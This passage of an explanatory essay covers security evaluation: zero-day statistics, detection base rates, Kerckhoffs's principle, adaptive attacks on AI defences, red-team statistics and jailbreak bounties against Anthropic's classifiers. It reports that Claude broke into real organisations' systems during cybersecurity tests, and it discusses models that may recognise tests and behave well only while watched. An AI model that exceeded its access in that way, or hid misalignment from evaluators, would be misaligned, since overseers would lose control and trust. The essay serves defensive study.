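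Anderson joked that Brian would send Microsoft so many reports that it would start filtering out his messages. By May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, really was getting too many reports. He complained about duplicates from people running the same tools on the same code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*.

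Different tools find different bugs. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI models less capable than the leading ones could rediscover vulnerabilities that an AI system had already found in heavily reviewed software. Four passes with one model found roughly 12 to 20 more of the flaws than a single pass. Splitting four passes among several models found even more, because the models missed partly different flaws.

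A higher overlap both helps and hurts Brian. If Paddy uses a public tool, Brian can run it too and find much of what Paddy finds, but he has less time to fix it. A researcher who reports a flaw privately commonly gives the maintainer 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. Lbath and colleagues point out that this custom assumes nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. That assumption was fair when the chance of a second discovery was 0.87% per 90 days, but not if a third of the bugs have a second finder.

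### How long zero-days last, and how many come to light

Ablon and Bogart estimate that the exploits in their data survived for 6.9 years on average after the group found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. No factor they tested, such as the type of flaw or whether the source code was open, reliably predicted how long an exploit would survive. Exploits that the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because the seller already knew about the flaw, though the study doesn't establish the reason.

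Some of the flaws disappeared unnoticed when a programmer rewrote the code for another reason. Exploits for those flaws stopped working on the latest version but still worked against anyone running an older one.

Bilge and Dumitras measured a different period, from the first sign of an attack to the day the vulnerability became public. Their employer, the antivirus company Symantec, had records of the programs that 11 million computers had downloaded. Once a flaw was public and Symantec could recognise the files that exploited it, Bilge and Dumitras searched the old records for those files. They found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which had not previously appeared on anyone's list of zero-days.

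Those attacks had lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with a median of 8 months and a mean of 312 days. Bilge and Dumitras treat these durations as lower bounds, because their records began in 2008 and some attacks may have started earlier. Their method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts already knew of, including attacks on websites and exploits whose files changed from one victim to the next.

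The 312 days and the 6.9 years are consistent because an attacker can hold a flaw for years before using it, and using it creates evidence that somebody may notice. Building the exploit takes little of that time, with a median of 22 days in the RAND data.

Defenders catch few zero-days in use. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, by Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google (2026), defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers used before a patch was public, and counts 90 exploited in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities grew by more than 300,000 entries over the decade that Lbath and colleagues studied, or about 30,000 a year on average, so 90 is about 0.3% of an average year's total.

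The true number is certainly higher, because the count includes only the cases that someone detected and disclosed. It probably misses the most cases in the products where attackers have the most success. About half of the 43 zero-days in business products were in security and networking equipment, such as firewalls. Most such devices on the edge of a network can't run the software that companies use to spot intruders on ordinary computers. Charrier and colleagues also suspect that attackers have become better at hiding their attacks on browsers, so part of the recent fall in browser zero-days may be due to missed detections.

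Most of these attacks exploited flaws that defenders had not seen before, but that belonged to categories they could have named in advance. About 35% of the vulnerabilities were memory-safety errors, which programmers have known about for decades. Many others came from failing to check input or to verify that a user had permission.

Most intruders don't need a zero-day. Ablon and Bogart think that many offensive operations, perhaps most, rely on flaws that are already public. Attackers use zero-days against targets that keep up with their patches, and can break into organisations that don't with older, cheaper exploits. In Bilge and Dumitras's data, 15 of the 18 zero-days reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. A small company is therefore much more likely to suffer from a publicly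 known flaw than from an undisclosed one, while a defence ministry has to worry about both.

### Recognising an attack for the first time

Defenders can't remove a flaw they don't know about, but they may still notice someone using it. One basic method, signature detection, looks for a pattern taken from a known attack, such as the exact contents of a malicious file. The other, anomaly detection, flags whatever departs from a record of normal activity.

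A signature detects an attack by matching it to something seen before. It rarely raises a false alarm, but a zero-day usually has no earlier sighting to match, which is why the attacks in Symantec's records could run for months on computers with antivirus software installed. Signatures can be broader than a single file. A pattern that describes how an exploit behaves will catch repackaged copies, and one that describes an intruder's usual tools may catch that intruder even when they get in through an unknown flaw.

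Anomaly detection can in principle catch all three kinds of unseen attack, because it requires no knowledge of the attack. If a payroll server that has never sent data abroad sends ten gigabytes there one night, defenders can notice the transfer without knowing how the attacker got in. But many harmless events are also unusual. Bilge and Dumitras suggest treating rare files with suspicion, since most zero-day attacks reach few machines, but rarity is weak evidence by itself. Their data contained 32 billion download reports on about 300 million different files, an average of only about a hundred reports per file, so a great many innocent files must also be rare.

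The trouble comes from the base rate, which is how common attacks are among the events a detector examines. Suppose 1 event in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000,000 events, 100 are hostile, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real.

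If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the staff will spend about 840 hours finding those 99 attacks, and they may well stop looking long before then. Bejtlich points out that a defender needs only one sign of an intruder, but this helps less when 99 out of 100 signs are false.

Catching more of the attacks barely helps, because even if the detector caught all 100, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Lowering the false positive rate helps far more. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 harmless events, a hundredth of the previous rate.

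A second check can achieve nearly the same thing. If another detector with the same error rates examines only the events that the first one flagged, and their errors are independent, about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. In practice, the two detectors are likely to make many of the same mistakes. For example, both would flag an accountant who works through the night once a year, when the tax return is due.

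Decoys like the planted "salaries" file avoid most of the problem. Suppose only 10 of the 100 hostile events involve opening the file, and one in a million harmless events does too. The guard then gets about 11 alarms, 10 of them real, without needing to know how the intruder got in. The other 90 hostile events raise no alarm, and an intruder who already knows where the real payroll database is has no need to open the decoy.

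## When the attacker can study the defence first

The guard has to fit the office building's locks before any burglar turns up. A burglar can then find out the make, buy the same lock and practise on it at home. Having to move first puts the defender at the greatest disadvantage when a defence is easy to study and slow to change.

An obvious remedy is to keep the defence secret, as the French army did with its codebooks in the nineteenth century.

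### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, argued against this remedy. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), he listed six requirements for an army's cipher. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "system" he meant the tables, codebooks and machines. The key, a short piece of information the correspondents agree on, stays secret.

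For practical reasons, Kerckhoffs wanted the French war ministry to accept only a cipher method that it could teach openly in military schools and that neighbouring countries were welcome to copy. An army that gives its codebook to every commander may lose a copy in any engagement, even if nobody betrays it. If it gives the book only to its top generals, few people can use the cipher. The ciphers were often weak as well. Kerckhoffs recounts that a coded dispatch reached the ministry one Sunday when the head of the cipher office was away, and a staff officer, the minister's son, read it within hours without the key.

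*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version of the principle, which is that the security of a cipher should lie only in the choice of keys, and its designer should treat everything else as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it as "the enemy knows the system". A defender who follows the principle may still keep the design private, but must plan as if the enemy had it.

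Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget Kerckhoffs's third requirement, that correspondents must be able to change the key at will. A leaked key does little lasting harm if they can replace it the same day, whereas a leaked design may take years to replace. But Kerckhoffs warned that an army on a long campaign can't count on changing its keys whenever it should, so easy key changes don't excuse a weak cipher.

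Secrecy also keeps out people who would have reported flaws. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) models the choice as a game and finds that hiding how a system works is generally worse for security than inviting wide scrutiny.

### A minimum of a maximum

Let *L*(*d*, *a*) be the attacker's chance of success when the defender uses defence *d* and the attacker uses attack *a*. An attacker who can see *d* will pick whichever *a* makes *L* largest. The defender should therefore choose the defence whose worst case is least bad:

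min over *d* of [ max over *a* of *L*(*d*, *a*) ]

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) gives a small example. An intruder already inside a network wants to reach a target machine before the defender's next check. The intruder has an 80% chance of arriving in time by either of two short routes, one through machine B and the other through machine C, and a 35% chance by a longer route through D and then E. The defender can protect one of these four machines, which cuts the intruder's chance to zero on any route through it and leaves the chances on the other routes unchanged.

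| Machine protected | Route through B | Route through C | Route through D and E | Intruder's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0% | 80% | 35% | 80% |
| C | 80% | 0% | 35% | 80% |
| D or E | 80% | 80% | 0% | 80% |

An intruder who can see which machine is protected always has an 80% chance of success. If the defender instead saw the intruder's route before choosing a machine to protect, the intruder's chance would be zero. Neither the machines nor either side's skills change between the two cases. Moving second is never a disadvantage in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, and here it raises the intruder's chance by 80 percentage points.

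The defender can win back much of this by choosing at random. If all four machines are equally likely to be protected, either short route succeeds 60% of the time. Tossing a coin to decide whether to protect B or C works better still. Each short route then succeeds 40% of the time and the long one 35%, so an intruder who knows about the coin, but not how it landed, has at best a 40% chance. The result of the toss works like a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, because it is the only secret and the next toss replaces it. A defender who always protects B might also hold the intruder to 40%, as long as the intruder has to guess between B and C. But once that secret leaks, the intruder's chance is 80% until the defender changes the plan.

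In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits to a plan, which may be random, and the attacker observes it before picking a target. According to *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026), Los Angeles International Airport and the US Coast Guard have used such games to schedule patrols. Kouam and Rass leave random plans out of their analysis because they think network defenders need clear instructions and find such plans hard to carry out.

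They look at deception instead. Suppose the defender plants hints that C is slightly more likely to be protected than B, and then protects B. An intruder who believes the hints takes the route through B and fails, but one who suspects a trick may go through C.

### Static and adaptive evaluation

The developer of an AI model also moves first. Once the model is in use, anyone with access can try inputs until one makes it fail. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, applied Kerckhoffs's principle to adversarial examples, which include adversarial images and other inputs altered to fool a model. They measure a model's weakness by its worst-case loss:

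E over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *x*′ with *D*(*x*, *x*′) < *ε* of *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) ]

Here *x* is an input such as a photograph, *y* is its correct label and *f* is the model. The attacker replaces *x* with an altered version *x*′, *D* measures how much the two differ, and *ε* is the most they may differ. *L* is now the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The E denotes an average over inputs, with the most damaging alteration allowed for each one. A developer who trains *f* to make this average small is again looking for the minimum of a maximum.

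A model's worst-case behaviour is much harder to measure than its average behaviour. Suppose a model fails on one input in a billion. A developer who tries a million random inputs has only a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, while an attacker deliberately searches for an input that causes one.

In a static evaluation, the developer tests the defence against a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive evaluation, the testers know how the defence works and tailor their attacks to it. Carlini and colleagues consider static evaluation a bare minimum, because people tuned existing attacks against older defences. Some defences stop the standard search tools from finding harmful inputs, but those inputs still exist.

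Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep something secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. By the same standard, the parameters of a trained model make a poor secret, because replacing them after a leak may require a long and expensive training run.

A weak defence can look good when it is tested only against attackers who don't know about it. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) examines privacy attacks that try to tell whether particular data was used to train a model. It scores them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One defence cut a naive attacker's score to 0.548, close to guessing, but an attacker who knew about the defence scored 0.694.

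The gap can be far larger for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but adaptive attackers succeeded against most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later reported smaller gaps between static and adaptive attacks. It tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email, and averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each defence. On one small model, the average was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. To save money, the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases per model, chosen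 because they were vulnerable, so the rates may not apply to ordinary use.

A static test can also lead a developer to choose the weaker defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares activation consistency training with another training method on five models. On one of the models, the other method did better against a fixed set of attacks, but adaptive attackers succeeded against it 57.4% of the time, compared with 37.0% for activation consistency training.

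Attackers gain nothing from moving second if the defence has no weakness to find. In Kouam and Rass's network, the intruder would be stuck if the defender could protect the target itself, where all the routes end. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) presents a similar case, proving that hostile input to an AI system that takes actions can't authorise an action or change which operation the system performs. In tests, adaptive attackers, including one with an insider's full knowledge, managed neither. The proof doesn't cover everything the model might write in its answers, which are protected by an ordinary defence that stopped 94% of a fixed set of attacks.

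### Training against one attack and facing another

Developers often defend a model through adversarial training, in which they attack it during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. The attacker moves second, so they can use an attack that the developer left out of training. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of advertisers who altered the pixels in their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

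Kang and colleagues measured how well protection against one attack carries over to others. They trained 48 image classifiers on photographs from 100 categories, using eight different attacks. Developers most often trained against L∞, an attack that may change every pixel but none by more than a set amount. The researchers' test, ImageNet-UA, checks how well this training protects against six of the other attacks. One, L1, limits the total change across all pixels. The others warp the image, alter its compressed form, or add artificial fog, snow or patterned noise.

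To score a model *M* against an attack *A*, they measured its accuracy at six distortion sizes, *ε*₁ to *ε*₆, and computed

UAR(*A*) = 100 × [ Σ Acc(*A*, *ε*ₖ, *M*) ] / [ Σ ATA(*A*, *ε*ₖ) ]

Acc is the model's accuracy under attack. ATA is the best accuracy that a standard model reached after training against *A* itself. If a classifier averages 30% accuracy under the snow attack, and one trained against snow averages 60%, the first classifier's UAR for snow is 50. The mUAR is the mean UAR over the six attacks.

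| Distortion size in L∞ training | Accuracy on unaltered images | UAR against L∞ | mUAR against the six others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to size 4, training against L∞ also helped against the other attacks. Between sizes 4 and 32, the score against L∞ rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the mUAR fell from 42.3 to 31.8. A developer who tested only against L∞ would have chosen size 16 and missed the decline in mUAR. Against the six other attacks, even the model trained at size 32 did more than twice as well as one with no adversarial training.

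Heavily trained models also did worse on unaltered photographs, but this does not seem to explain the decline. A model trained against L2, an attack that limits the overall size of the change, scored only 68.3 on unaltered images and still had an mUAR of 50.5. Kang and colleagues suggest that the L∞ models were fitted too closely to L∞.

Training against L∞ and L2 attacks together took twice as much computing as training against L2 alone, but raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image alterations and uses no attacks, raised another classifier's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its accuracy on unaltered images.

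### A formal account of unforeseen attacks

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) ask when protection should carry over from one threat model to another. They define a threat model *N* as a rule that gives, for each input *x*, the set *N*(*x*) of versions the attacker may substitute for it. The developer trains against a source threat model *S*, and the attacker uses a target threat model *T*.

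If *S* includes everything in *T*, the attacker is foreseen, and the expected loss under *T* can't exceed the expected loss under *S*. If *T* includes everything in *S* and more, the attacker is unforeseen. For example, a guard who has prepared for a burglar with a crowbar and a drill is ready for one with only a crowbar, but a burglar with a crowbar, a drill and a ladder is unforeseen. The expected loss under *T* is then at least as large as under *S*, and the developer doesn't know how much larger.

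Dai and colleagues put a limit on the difference. They treat the model as a feature extractor *h*, which turns an input into a list of numbers, followed by a classifier that reads the list. The variation *V*(*h*, *N*) is the greatest distance between the feature lists of two permitted versions of the same input, averaged over inputs. Their theorem implies that

*L*_T(*f*) − *L*_S(*f*) ≤ *ρ* · *σ* · *V*(*h*, *T*)

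where *L*_T and *L*_S are the expected losses under the two threat models, and *ρ* and *σ* cap how sharply the loss and the classifier can react to a change in what they receive. If no permitted alteration moves the features far, the classifier's output can't move far either, so the loss stays close to what it was.

The developer can't measure *V*(*h*, *T*), because *T* is unknown. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that there is an expansion function *s* such that *V*(*h*, *T*) is at most *s*(*V*(*h*, *S*)). If so, a developer who reduces *V*(*h*, *S*), the variation under the known attack, also lowers the upper limit on variation under the unknown one.

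The argument depends on whether that function exists. Dai and colleagues prove that it exists for certain simple linear models and pixel-change attacks. It need not exist if the developer trained against no attack, because the variation under *S* is then zero for every model and provides no information. They leave the question open for neural networks. However, they measured 315 saved versions of trained networks for each of two source attacks, and a straight line with a fairly small slope was enough in every case they tried.

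The limit can also be too loose to be useful. Suppose *ρ* and *σ* are both 1, the variation under the known attack is 0.2, and the expansion function triples it. The loss could then rise by as much as 0.6, which is a large increase if losses run from 0 to 1.

Penalising variation during training helped, but not enough to make the models safe. For one classifier of small photographs, accuracy under the worst of several attacks rose from 2.48% to 12.59%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 82.83% to 72.91%.

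The 2022 definition fits some real cases badly. An attacker who adds snow to a picture may be unable to make every change that L∞ allows, so neither threat model contains the other. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that *T* contain *S*. It bounds the difference in loss between any two attacks using the sum of how far each can move the model's output from its output on the unaltered input. Training can directly reduce the known attack's part of that sum, but the developer can only hope that the unknown attack's part shrinks too. The paper also covers new attacks that arrive over time, and allows the defender a grace period of higher losses in which to retrain.

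Some recent language-model defences handle attacks they were not trained on much better than the 2019 image defences did. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence with one version trained only on plainly worded harmful requests. That version rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, compared with 96.58% for a version trained on three families of attack. It also refused about 10% of the requests in a test for excessive refusals. The attacks in this comparison came from families that researchers already knew, but an attacker who studies the defence can look for others.

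### Unequal standards of proof

A defence paper has to convince readers that no permitted attack can break the defence, while an attack paper needs only one attack that works. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that this discourages people from working on defences. He sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security research and found 644 about attacks and 518 about defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. He could compute the ratio for 15 of another 21 surveys, and it averaged 2.15 to 1.

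These ratios depend heavily on which reviews he included. Adding up the 16 reviews' own totals, which counts a paper once for every review that cites it, gives a ratio of 1.40. Leaving out one review of attacks, which cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, lowers that to 1.10. Leaving out one review of provable defences instead, which cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers, raises it to 1.92. Companies also have reasons to keep their defences private, so there is probably more defensive work than published papers show.

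Zhang observes that reviewers hold defences to a higher standard than attacks. An attack can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and data sets, withstand attackers who adapt, and leave the model useful. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since a claim about every attack needs more support than a claim about one. But reviewers don't have to accept attacks that work only in unusually easy conditions, which Zhang says they often do.

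Zhang accepts that researchers should study attacks first in newer topics, because nobody can design good defences against threats they don't understand. He doubts that this argument applies to adversarial examples, which researchers have studied for years, and notes that the gap between attack and defence papers widened as the field grew.

### Whether such an attacker is realistic

Few real attackers know everything about a defence or have unlimited time and computing power. A developer might reasonably object that a defence which fails against an attacker with these advantages could still stop everyone who actually attacks it.

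Carlini and colleagues insist on limits even for the fully informed attacker in these tests. An attacker who could change a photograph without restriction could replace a cat with a dog, and no classifier should call the result a cat. They also say that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model doesn't refute the defence's claims, although it may show that the defence is of little practical use.

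Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much computing it takes to break. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computing than anyone has. But they don't count a defence as secure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors, which many attackers could rent.

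Kerckhoffs answered the same complaint in 1883. Some authorities held that wartime orders need to stay secret for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. He replied that some messages, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, matter for much longer. And once the enemy has broken one message, they can immediately read every other message sent with the same key. A first attack that takes a lot of work can therefore make later ones easy, as can an attack on an AI model if the person who finds it shares it.

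Shannon assumed an attacker with unlimited computing power. Later cryptographers limited that power but still assumed the attacker could come up with any attack that exists. In *Gaming security by obscurity*, Pavlovic (2011) argues that real attackers have limited ingenuity too, and asks whether a system could gain some security by learning an attacker's methods and adapting to them. This would let the defender sometimes move second.

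Planning only for a perfect attacker can also hide differences that matter against ordinary ones. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) models attackers who usually, but not always, choose their best option. It finds that even when these attackers rarely make mistakes, the best plan against them may be quite different from the best plan against an attacker who never does. In Kouam and Rass's network, for example, an intruder who sees the defence and responds perfectly has an 80% chance of success whichever machine the defender protects, so the worst case gives no reason to prefer one. But an intruder who picks one of the three routes at random succeeds 38% of the time if the defender protects B, and 53% if the defender protects D.

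## What a red team's result does and does not prove

A successful break-in proves that a system is insecure, at least against people with the red team's skills and access, but it is harder to say what a failed attempt proves.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of the panel that advised the US Air Force, states that tiger teams can only reveal flaws, and that if a team fails, the security of the system remains unknown.

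Anderson thought that even a successful test showed the owner less than it seemed to. The owner can repair every flaw the team reports and still have no assurance that the team found them all. The results also depend heavily on who is on the team. If the owner of the office building hires a locksmith, who gets in through two of the forty doors, the owner can fix those two, but the locksmith may never have noticed the loading hatch.

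Before the Air Force could keep secrets of several classification levels on one computer, Anderson wrote, someone would have to show conclusively that a malicious user could not take control. Trying particular attacks cannot show this, because it is a claim about every possible attack. His panel recommended starting from a model of what "secure" means and building the system to match it. A red team's failure to break into such a system would add to other reasons for confidence, whereas for an ordinary system of the time it would have been almost the only reason.

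Owners are tempted to claim more than a red team's result proves. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, recall that Honeywell, which made Multics, at first turned down an Air Force proposal to improve the system's security because the company considered it secure enough. The Air Force ran its test partly to change Honeywell's mind. According to Karger and Schell, Honeywell later falsely stated in a press release that the Air Force had found some problems, that they were all fixed and that the Air Force now "certified" Multics.

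### The trap door in Multics

Karger and Schell's team looked for flaws in Multics and also planted trap doors, which are hidden ways past a system's controls. They wanted to see whether Honeywell's quality checks would catch the trap doors and whether the company would ship them to customers. One, on an older processor that Honeywell was phasing out, required a password so that ordinary testing would not trigger it by accident. The team put another into the development system at MIT, and Honeywell delivered it to the Air Force's computer at the Pentagon.

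The Air Force published the team's report in 1974, with a brief hint about this second trap door. Nobody found it until about a year later, when General Motors was auditing its own copy of Multics and a routine returned an odd error. A flaw in the trap door caused the error, so a better-made one might have stayed hidden longer. The trap door was harmless as installed, but changing a single instruction would have made it dangerous.

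In *Security: Where Testing Fails*, Irvine works out how hard it is to find a trap door by trying inputs. Suppose someone has altered a system so that they can take complete control in one attempt by entering a particular eight-character name and a particular eight-character password. There are about 10^19 possible names and as many passwords, so a tester would have to try about 10^38 combinations to rule the trap door out. She estimates that a billion fast machines would need about 100 trillion years to do this.

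Reading the code is a better method, but it can fail too. Irvine mentions a 1960s tiger team that told an operating system's developers it had planted something in their code, and the developers still could not find it. A compiler is the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Ken Thompson later built one that inserted a trap door into the Unix operating system and left no trace in the source. Karger and Schell say he took the idea from the 1974 report.

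An owner can also measure how good a search is by planting flaws. If the red team finds no other flaws, that is stronger evidence that few exist when it has found nine of ten planted flaws than when it has found two. This works only if the real flaws are about as easy to find as the planted ones.

Something similar happened by accident at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, which found three cases where Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with outside evaluators, staff realised that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. They then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet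 access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as severe.

The wider search found all four known cases, which served as planted flaws. This is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the people who designed the wider search already knew what the four looked like.

### What 3,000 failed attempts show

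Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to get a harmful answer from an AI model, and every attempt fails. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^3000. That is below 5% when *p* is more than about 0.1%, so the testers can be 95% confident that *p* is no higher than about 0.1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on *p* after *n* attempts without a success is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

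The 95% figure means that if *p* had been above 0.1%, a test of this size would have produced at least one success at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the model is safe.

At a success rate of 0.1%, 10,000 attempts would produce about ten successes, and the chance of at least one is 99.995%. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the testers haven't ruled out a rate at which a determined attacker is almost sure to succeed. To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, they would need 3 million attempts without a success. A model that handles a billion queries a day receives 3 million in about four minutes.

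The attempts may not be independent either. If the testers reworded each of 30 ideas 100 times, and the wording made no difference, they effectively made only 30 attempts. The limit is then about 10%, a hundred times higher.

A larger test does not fix the remaining weakness, which is that *p* describes the testers' attempts and not the attackers'. A guard who tries 3,000 random keys in a lock learns how often a random key opens it, but nothing about a burglar who has copied the right one. AI testers can make this mistake by sending a model only single messages. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's warning that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

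Skilled attackers also make their mistakes away from the target. Karger and Schell's team debugged its attack programs on a different Multics computer before using them on the one at MIT. A defender who estimated the team's success rate from the attempts on MIT's machine would have missed most of its failures and had very little time to learn from the rest.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in testing

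A test usually records only whether each attempt worked. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close each attempt came. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can fail 99 times and succeed on the hundredth. They call a query's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

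When a model receives a great many queries, much of the danger comes from the few with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues therefore study how the top of the range rises as the number of queries grows. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. For large *n*, they find that it approximately follows

*Q*(*n*) = exp(−*C* · *n*^(−*k*))

where *C* and *k* are constants that they estimate from the ten highest values in the test. The formula implies that −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by the same factor every time *n* grows tenfold. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest members of a sample, gives some reason to expect this pattern, although it doesn't guarantee it.

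This example uses invented numbers and a factor of one half. The developer measures the first two rows and forecasts the others.

| Queries (*n*) | −ln *Q*(*n*) | *Q*(*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 1.25 | 29% |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably see no failures. But among 100,000 queries of the same kind, the developer should expect one that causes a failure more than a quarter of the time.

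Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one query will succeed when users send many different queries once each. This chance can be high even if no single query is likely to succeed. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of success, there is an 86% chance that at least one succeeds.

To test the method, the researchers had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used small samples to predict how effective the most effective query in a larger sample would be. Predictions from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. Their method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores, instead of focusing on the highest ones, underestimated it in 72%.

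With a tenfold margin of error, if the forecast for the worst query is 1%, the true figure could easily be 0.1% or 10%. That may be precise enough for a developer to decide whether to delay a release, but not to promise that nothing will go wrong.

The method had mixed success at guiding red teams. Jones and colleagues used it to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. It picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When one option was more than a hundred times as effective as the other, the method was right 79% of the time.

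The forecasts cover larger numbers of queries, but not different kinds of query. Jones and colleagues assume that queries in deployment come from the same source as the test queries, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. Developers can instead search for the worst possible query, but they may find failures so rare that no user would meet them, or search in the wrong place and miss the failures that matter.

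### Bounties on Anthropic's classifiers

Developers can also pay outsiders to attack their systems. Anthropic did this for its constitutional classifiers, filters that check what users send to a model and what the model answers. It trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty of up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak of a prototype, which here meant a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a version that refused fewer.

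In February 2025 the company invited the public to attack the newer version. In about a week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on a series of eight questions. Four people got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The first result did not rule out the second, although the new version may have been weaker. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a success limits the rate to at most about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 3,700 hours would produce between three and four, and the public found one.

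The participants in the first bounty also spent an average of about 16 hours each, so the result is weak evidence of what one person could do in a year. Someone who expects to earn more than $15,000 by selling a jailbreak, or who wants to use it, has no reason to report it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that red teamers testing a later, cheaper design found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. If those attempts were a random sample of what attackers will do, the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious vulnerabilities would be about 1 in 42,000 attempts. For universal jailbreaks, 1,700 hours without a success gives an upper limit of about one per 570 hours, which is weaker than the limit from the first bounty. The newer design may well be better, but 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak are not enough on their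 own to show that.

A filter can also have a clean record because nobody has noticed a gap in it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers for chemical and biological risks had contained a gap for eleven months, and it retroactively lowered its assessment of the protection they had provided, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### When the model may recognise the test

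Unlike a lock, an AI model may be able to tell when it is being tested. This matters most when testers are looking for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. If the model recognises the test, it may behave well only while the test lasts, so testers learn little from a result that shows no misalignment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company was very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment. The argument drew on experience with earlier models, knowledge of Anthropic's training methods, and tests of the models' behaviour. The company rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

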